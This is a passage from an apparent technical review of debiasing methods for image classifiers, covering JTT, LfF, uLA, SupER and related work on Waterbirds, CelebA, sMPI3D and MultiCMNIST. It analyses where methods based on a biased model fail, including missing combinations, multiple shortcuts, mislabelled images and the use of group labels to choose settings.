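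On Waterbirds, with CLIP's ResNet-50, the projection method's biased probe found 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and JTT found 44. But 44.3% of the images the probe flagged belonged to that group, compared with 24.1% for JTT. Some of the other flagged images may be landbirds on water, which also conflict with the correlation. Unlike JTT, the probe also corrects for class frequencies, which probably kept many waterbirds on water off its list.

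The table separates the two parts of the method by worst-group accuracy.

| Training on CLIP ResNet-50 features | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary probe | 7.9% | 11.9% | 75.4% |
| Projection, no frequency correction | 54.4% | 29.4% | 86.2% |
| Frequency correction, no projection | 81.6% | 70.0% | 89.2% |
| Both | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| Frequency correction with true groups | 86.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

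The projection added 21 points on CelebA but less than three on the other datasets. With both parts of the method, the pseudo-groups worked almost as well as true group labels. The method trains only 4,096 weights, but unlike uLA it needs group labels for validation, because Zhu and colleagues chose models by worst-group validation accuracy. It also needs a text encoder to supply the class directions, and purely visual encoders such as DINOv2 don't have one.

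Some recent work still doesn't use a pretrained encoder for its biased model. When *Bias In, Bias Out?* has no group labels for CelebA, it trains an ordinary supervised network for one pass over the data and uses its predictions as the bias attribute, much as JTT did. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) freezes a vision transformer and trains only small prompts and a classifier, using estimated group labels. On four benchmarks, it reports worst-group accuracy 0.7 to 4.7 points higher than the best earlier methods that don't use group labels.

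In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) replace the biased model with a search for pairs of images from different classes that a frozen encoder places close together. On UrbanCars, a benchmark with two bias attributes, 94.8% of the closest of these pairs shared at least one bias attribute, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. The method then learns a single linear map that moves the close pairs apart and keeps images of the same class together. It works with CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv3, which has no text encoder in this setup. SelecMix had also used similarity, but it first had to train a biased model with labels and a contrastive loss.

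Mertia and colleagues report 81.18% accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group, against 38.71% for an ordinary probe on CLIP and 61.29% for the best competing method. They give the same figure for the ordinary probe's overall accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying error. The method still needs training images that conflict with the bias, because each pair that shares a bias attribute contains one aligned and one conflicting image. On the BFFHQ portraits, it performed better with more conflicting images.

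## Where methods based on a biased model fail to generalise

No method can upweight or compare bias-conflicting images if the training data contain none. Learning from failure (LfF), just train twice (JTT) and their successors also assume that the data have one main shortcut, that it is easier to learn than the target attribute, and that an image with a high loss is an exception to the shortcut rather than mislabelled. Most also need group labels to choose their settings. Any of these assumptions can fail outside the usual benchmarks.

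### Combinations missing from the training data

Tsirigotis and colleagues built a dataset called sMPI3D from photographs of a robotic arm holding an object in one of six shapes and six colours. The task is to name the shape, and colour is the bias attribute. In training, each shape appears in only two to five of the colours, although every shape and every colour is equally common overall. The test set contains all 36 combinations in equal numbers. For example, a network might train on red cubes and blue spheres and then have to name the shape of a blue cube.

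The table gives accuracy on the whole test set, averaged over five random choices of the missing combinations.

| Method | 2 colours per shape | 3 colours | 4 colours | 5 colours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Test images with a familiar combination | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Standard training | 31.9% | 47.7% | 71.9% | 83.1% |
| GroupDRO (uses colour labels) | 31.2% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 82.2% |
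| JTT | 31.9% | 48.9% | 67.8% | 83.3% |
| Logit correction | 31.3% | 45.0% | 61.7% | 94.6% |
| uLA | 59.6% | 80.5% | 91.1% | 98.1% |

Standard training's accuracy is close to the share of familiar combinations, which is the score a network would get if it classified every familiar combination correctly and every new one wrongly. Getting every new one wrong is worse than guessing, so the network has probably learned which shapes never come in blue and ruled them out. JTT and GroupDRO do no better.

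Reweighting can't solve this problem. It tries to make the training loss match the loss on a test set with different group sizes:

$$\sum_g p_{\mathrm{test}}(g)\,\bar\ell_g=\sum_g p_{\mathrm{train}}(g)\,\frac{p_{\mathrm{test}}(g)}{p_{\mathrm{train}}(g)}\,\bar\ell_g .$$

Here $\bar\ell_g$ is the average loss in group $g$, and the fraction is the weight of each image in that group. If 25 of 1,000 training images show boats on roads and a quarter of the test images do, each of the 25 gets a weight of 10. If only one training image showed a boat on a road, its weight would be 250. If none did, the weight would be undefined and there would be no image to apply it to. Disentangled feature augmentation could in principle create the missing combinations by swapping features, but it learns to separate target from bias by giving extra weight to the exceptions, so it also needs some in the training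 set.

Logit correction is more likely to generalise, at least when it uses the true colours. If blue cubes never occur in training, the correction for "cube" on a blue object is ln 0, or minus infinity. The corrected probability of "cube" is then zero whatever score the network gives it, so training on blue objects doesn't push that score up or down, whereas standard training pushes it down on every blue object. Neither method trains the network on blue cubes, but with logit correction, what the network has learned from red cubes may carry over to them.

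This may be why logit correction reached 94.6% with five colours per shape. To score that high, it must have named at least two-thirds of the new combinations correctly, even if it named every familiar one correctly. The paper's summary omits this result and states that no earlier method's accuracy exceeded the share of familiar combinations. It is unclear why logit correction did not help with fewer colours.

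With three colours per shape, uLA classified at least 61% of the new combinations correctly. Tsirigotis and colleagues credit this to self-supervised pretraining rather than to the biased model. On this dataset there was a large gap between uLA and a version that used the true colours, so the biased model had not identified colour well. A linear probe for shape, trained on the same kind of encoder without debiasing, scored 66.1%, more than halfway from standard training's score to uLA's.

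Missing combinations are probably common in practice, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Two classes and ten binary bias attributes would make 2,048 groups, so a training set the size of Waterbirds (4,795 images) would average about two images per group.

### Waterbirds without conflicting images

One recent result seems to contradict the argument about reweighting. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on a version of Waterbirds whose training set has only 1,101 waterbirds on water and 3,694 landbirds on land. LfF still raised worst-group accuracy from 46.4% to 61.5%.

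The table shows worst-group accuracy on this dataset and four others. CNC is Correct-N-Contrast, and SupER is the method that Liu and colleagues propose.

| Method | Waterbirds, 95% aligned | Waterbirds, 100% aligned | MetaShift, hardest | Spawrious, one-to-one hard | Spawrious, many-to-many hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 64.9% | 46.4% | 52.6% | 71.1% | 50.7% |
| LfF | 79.1% | 61.5% | 59.5% | 62.9% | 48.6% |
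| JTT | 86.4% | 61.3% | 53.0% | 59.7% | 45.2% |
| CNC | 86.5% | 62.1% | 49.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Reweighting by true group | 89.3% | 56.4% | – | 75.9% | 50.7% |
| GroupDRO | 87.2% | 56.5% | – | 76.4% | 49.9% |
| SupER | 84.4% | 79.7% | 71.4% | 83.8% | 79.9% |

Class balance could account for two-thirds of LfF's 15-point gain on the fully aligned Waterbirds, so most of the gain probably does not come from finding exceptions. Reweighting by true group also gained ten points there. Only two groups are left in that dataset, each containing a whole class, so this reweighting amounts to counting waterbirds about three times as much as landbirds.

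The validation set may also have helped, because it still contained 133 waterbirds on land and 466 landbirds on water. Liu and colleagues stopped training SupER when its worst-group validation accuracy peaked, which they say they did to match earlier work. If they treated the other methods the same way, all the methods benefited indirectly from these conflicting images.

It is also impossible for any method to determine from these images and labels alone whether the task is to name the bird or the background. Liu and colleagues consider what would change if the task were to name the background instead. Every label in this training set would stay the same, so a method that uses only the images and labels would produce the same classifier for both tasks. That classifier would be wrong about a waterbird on land in one of the tasks, because the correct label is "waterbird" in the first and "land",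 which is the same label as "landbird", in the second.

Deciding which attribute matters requires a further assumption or input. LfF assumes that the attribute that is easier to learn is the shortcut. SupER uses a short text prompt, in this case "a bird". CLIP marks the parts of each photograph that match the prompt, and SupER divides the image's representation into one part that should depend on those regions and another that should depend on the rest. It classifies new images using only the first part. Because the prompt is the same for every image, CLIP's own associations between waterbirds and water have less influence. SupER should work less well when the target and bias attributes belong to the same object, as hair colour and gender do. Its accuracy also depends on the prompt's wording. On Spawrious, replacing "dog" with "animal" in the prompt lowered worst-group accuracy by an average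 of 4.8 points.

Spawrious also shows that group reweighting can have no effect. In its many-to-many versions, two dog breeds appear on one pair of backgrounds and two other breeds on another pair, and the test set swaps the backgrounds. Every training group has 3,168 images, so reweighting by group gives them all equal weight, and its score is identical to that of standard training.

LfF scored below standard training on all five versions of Spawrious for which Liu and colleagues report its results, and JTT did so on four of the five. Liu and colleagues left out the sixth version for both methods because the results were consistently poor or unstable. CNC also starts from a first network's predictions, but it beat standard training by 10 to 28 points on all six versions. Those predictions may therefore still be useful for choosing which images to compare, even when repeating the images that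 network misclassified does not help. CNC did not beat standard training on the hardest version of MetaShift, where dogs appear with boats and surfboards in training and on shelves in the test set.

### More than one shortcut

A biased model usually follows the strongest shortcut, so a method based on it can leave a weaker one in place. Park and colleagues tested this on MultiCMNIST, where each digit's background has one colour on the left and another on the right. The left colour matches the digit in 99% of training images and the right colour in 95%. If mismatches on the two sides are independent, about 9,405 of every 10,000 images would match both colours, 495 would conflict only with the right colour, 95 only with the left, and 5 with both.

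The table gives accuracy on each kind of test image. DebiAN, an earlier method designed for several unknown biases, trains a second network to divide images into groups that the classifier treats differently. The last column shows a supervised version of DeFund, which uses the rank loss to train its biased model. Park and colleagues took the figures for LfF and DebiAN from the DebiAN paper.

| Colours that match the digit | Standard training | LfF's biased model | LfF | DebiAN | Rank loss |
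|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Left only | 96.6% | 98.8% | 4.7% | 95.6% | 97.0% |
| Right only | 29.3% | 3.2% | 98.6% | 76.5% | 79.1% |
| Neither | 7.6% | 1.3% | 5.1% | 16.0% | 18.3% |
| Average | 58.4% | 50.8% | 52.0% | 72.0% | 73.6% |

LfF replaced one shortcut with the other. Its biased model followed the colour on the left almost perfectly, so the debiased model's training concentrated on images where that colour did not match the digit. In 95% of those images the colour on the right still matched, so the debiased model learned to use it instead. Accuracy on images where only the left colour matched fell from 96.6% to 4.7%, and average accuracy also fell.

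The rank loss produced a biased model that failed on exceptions to each colour. Its accuracy was 41.6% when only the left colour matched and 8.7% when only the right one did. Upweighting this model's errors avoided the swap, but accuracy was still only 18.3% when neither colour matched, where guessing gives 10%. These images are so rare that finding them all might not be enough.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) describes the general problem that mitigating one shortcut amplifies others. This amplification is hard to detect when group labels cover only one bias attribute. For example, LfF would have appeared to succeed on MultiCMNIST if the test had recorded only the left colour.

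### Hard images that are not exceptions

A high loss can mean that an image conflicts with the shortcut, that it is difficult for some other reason, or that its label is wrong. Medical images are a good test because all three are likely. Park and colleagues combined chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR and NIH collections and trained networks to distinguish X-rays with pneumonia from those with no finding. In the training set, 3,600 of the 4,000 images with pneumonia came from MIMIC-CXR, and 3,600 of the 4,000 with no finding came from NIH. A network could therefore classify 90% of these images correctly just by recognising their source.

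LfF scored 25.2% on bias-conflicting test images, while JTT scored 47.9% and the supervised version of DeFund scored 56.8%. In a separate analysis, Park and colleagues report 29.8% for standard training. The test set has 250 images, about half of them conflicting, so LfF and standard training differ by about six images. LfF did not help, but a difference this small is weak evidence that it did harm.

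Standard training scored 95.2% on aligned images and 29.8% on conflicting ones, so the source of an X-ray was clearly easier for the network to use than the signs of pneumonia. The usual explanation, that the bias attribute was not easy enough, therefore doesn't fit this failure. However, errors were a poor guide to which images conflicted, as only 52% of the training images that the standard network misclassified were conflicting. With the rank loss, the share was 56%, and the error set included 70% of all conflicting images instead of 54%, but it still contained more than 400 aligned images. Some of these may have been hard to diagnose and others mislabelled, and the experiment does not separate the two.

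JTT worked better on CheXpert, another collection of chest X-rays, so these methods can work on some X-ray data. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 60.4% but lowered average accuracy from 89.8% to 75.2%.

Wrong labels are a more basic problem, because a biased model cannot distinguish mislabelled examples from correctly labelled ones that don't fit the shortcut. LfF even trains its biased network with a loss designed to make networks less sensitive to wrong labels.

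Wrong labels could do damage because giving more weight to the biased model's errors also gives more weight to mislabelled images. Suppose 1% of 10,000 boat and car images conflict with the background shortcut, and 1% of all labels are wrong. A perfectly biased model would make 198 errors: 99 on genuine exceptions, such as a car on water labelled "car", and 99 on ordinary images with the wrong label, such as a boat on water labelled "car". If the second network counts each error 50 times, mislabelled images rise from 1% to 25% of the total weight.

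The second network could also lower its loss on the upweighted images by reversing the shortcut instead of learning to recognise vehicles. All the upweighted images with water are labelled "car" and all those with road are labelled "boat", but the label matches the vehicle in only half of them. The problem is smaller when there are fewer wrong labels than exceptions, but at 99.5% alignment only 0.5% of images are exceptions, so even a small label error rate would matter.

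### Which feature counts as the shortcut

Li and colleagues object to the assumption that the simpler feature is the spurious one. The assumption holds for Colored MNIST when the task is to name the digit, but it would be wrong if the task were to name the colour. Nam and colleagues partly answer this objection with their finding that a bias attribute does little harm when the target is easier to learn than the attribute, so there may be nothing to correct in that case. But a user who doesn't know the bias attribute can't tell in advance which case applies, and an unnecessary correction could lower accuracy.

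Li and colleagues propose a method called NSF (neutralising spurious features), which looks at where images lie in the representation instead of how quickly a network learns them. It starts from a network trained in the standard way and works as follows:

1. Compute the average representation of each class.
2. In each class, separate the images that lie closer to another class's average from those that lie closer to their own.
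3. Average the two sets separately, then take the midpoint as an estimate of where the class would be without the spurious correlation.
4. Learn to rescale each feature so that images move towards the midpoint for their class.
5. Train a new classifier on equal numbers of images from the two sets.

The theory behind it uses a simple model in which the target $y$ and the bias attribute $a$ are each 1 or −1, and the two agree with probability $\rho$. The representation is $(Ba,\,y)$ plus noise in other directions, where $B$ is the strength of the bias feature. The class averages are then $\pm\big((2\rho-1)B,\,1\big)$. A conflicting example of class 1, at $(-B,\,1)$, lies closer to the wrong average when

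$$(2\rho-1)B^2>1 .$$

$B$ has to exceed only about 1.05 at 95% alignment but 2.24 at 60% alignment, so the method could miss a moderate spurious correlation. It assumes that the bias is prominent in the representation instead of assuming that the bias is easy to learn. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit the method when biases are weaker.

To test an easier target with little bias to remove, they swapped the attributes in CelebA so that the network predicted gender and hair colour was the bias attribute. The method did little harm, raising worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 92.4% while lowering average accuracy from 98.6% to 95.8%.

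In the usual direction, the rescaling method reached 91.1% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 84.3% on the worst CelebA group. However, Li and colleagues trained the rescaling on the validation set. In the Waterbirds validation set, each type of bird appears almost equally often on both backgrounds, so the method had many more exceptions to learn from than the training set offers, even though it used no group labels.

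### Choosing settings without group labels

Tsirigotis and colleagues list worst-group accuracy for standard training with and without group labels for validation. On CelebA, it was 77.8% with the labels and 47.2% without them. On Waterbirds, it was 86.7% with them and 72.6% without. The results with and without labels apparently come from different papers, so other differences in training may account for part of the gap.

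Even so, JTT also used group labels for validation, and compared with standard training given the same information, it has no advantage on Waterbirds and leads by about three points on CelebA. LfF has no advantage on either dataset. The same comparison lists JTT at 86.0% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, and LfF at 75.2% and 77.2%. Much of the apparent benefit of a biased model may therefore come from choosing settings with group labels. JTT's fall to 40.6% on CelebA when settings were chosen by average accuracy supports this explanation.

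Papers also disagree about which methods need group labels. JTT needs them for validation and uLA needs none, but the comparison by Li and colleagues lists the two the other way round. SupER does without group labels only in training, though Liu and colleagues describe it as free of them.

A small number of group labels is hard to use well. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, tested methods with group labels for about 10% of the training images. In Waterbirds this meant 508 labelled images, with only five in the smallest group. GroupDRO trained on just the labelled images scored 44% on the minority group, compared with 60% for standard training on all the images.

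Their own method, Worst-off DRO, also uses the unlabelled images. It trains on whichever assignment of these images to groups gives the highest loss, among those that fit the estimated group sizes. It needs no separate biased model, so it avoids a weakness of two-stage methods, where mistakes in the first stage carry over into the second. Accuracy on the minority group rose to 65% on Waterbirds and from 45% to 49% on CelebA. GroupDRO with all the group labels scored 83% and 80% respectively.

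Worst-off DRO still shares with LfF and JTT the assumption that images with a high loss belong to rare groups. The worst assignment of group labels tends to put these images into small groups with a high weight, so a mislabelled image could again count as a member of a rare group. Lokhande and colleagues also object on ethical grounds to guessing group labels. When the bias attribute is age or gender, a guess may be wrong or may reveal something that a person chose not to disclose.

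### Broader comparisons

Simple baselines also weaken the case for elaborate methods. Idrissi and colleagues (2022), cited by Park and colleagues, found that balancing the classes was already a strong baseline for predicting hair colour in CelebA, where most people in both the blond and non-blond classes are women. The class imbalance makes it hard to tell how far a method corrects the spurious correlation.

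Park and colleagues therefore removed most of the non-blond women, so that non-blond people were mostly men and blond people mostly women. This made the spurious correlation stronger and the classes less imbalanced. With labels for 10% of the images, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 79.2% on the original dataset to 70.6% on this version, and DeFund's fell from 80.8% to 75.1%. DeFund's lead grew from 1.6 points to 4.5.

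Some newer benchmarks have no class imbalance. Liu and colleagues also use SpuCo Dogs, which Joshi, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its training set has 10,500 small dogs, mostly indoors, and 10,500 big dogs, mostly outdoors, with 500 exceptions in each class. Balancing the classes can't improve results here, so a gain is better evidence that a method has reduced reliance on the background.

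Results on the older benchmarks are hard to compare because the baselines vary so much. The table gives worst-group accuracy from four studies, except that the figures from Lokhande and colleagues are for accuracy on the smallest group. The figures from *Change is Hard*, the 2023 comparison of 20 methods, are those reprinted in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*.

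| Study | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, GroupDRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, GroupDRO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *Just Train Twice* | 72.6% | 91.4% | 47.2% | 88.9% |
| Lokhande and colleagues | 60% | 83% | 45% | 80% |
| *Change is Hard* | 69.1% | 78.6% | 62.6% | 89.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 64.9% | 87.2% | – | – |

GroupDRO's advantage over standard training on Waterbirds ranges from 9.5 to 23 points, although the methods and the dataset are nominally the same. If a paper copies its baselines from another paper, its new method may appear to gain several points for reasons unrelated to the method's design.

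Liu and colleagues suggest that some methods have become too closely fitted to Waterbirds. As a reference, they trained and tested a network on the bird alone, with the background removed, and it reached 85.6% on the worst group. JTT, CNC and the three strongest methods that use group labels all scored higher on the ordinary images, which would be suspicious if 85.6% were the most a network could reach from the bird alone. But Kirichenko and colleagues reached 95.5% with a network trained and tested on birds against plain grey, so the lower reference probably reflects how Liu and colleagues trained their network.

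Simple methods also did well in the results reprinted from *Change is Hard*. Resampling the training data came within two points of GroupDRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift. On MetaShift, the better of the two beat standard training by only three points, 85.6% to 82.6%.

The 2025 paper that reprints them proposes a loss that makes a classifier rely less on differences between backgrounds within a class and more on differences between classes on the same background. Training with this loss requires group labels. The paper reports the best or joint best worst-group accuracy on four image datasets, but its method leads the next one by only 0.9 points on Waterbirds, 1.1 on MetaShift and 0.4 on a version of Colored MNIST, and ties at 91.4% on CelebA.

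The competing methods ranked differently on different datasets. Progressive data expansion reached 90.3% on Waterbirds and 91.0% on CelebA. ElRep, which penalises the size of the final representation, reached 88.8% and 91.4%. On MetaShift, they scored 78.1% and 72.1% respectively, below the 82.6% from standard training. The Waterbirds and CelebA figures come from the papers that introduced the methods, while the MetaShift figures come from tests run for the 2025 study, so less careful tuning in those tests may explain part of the drop.
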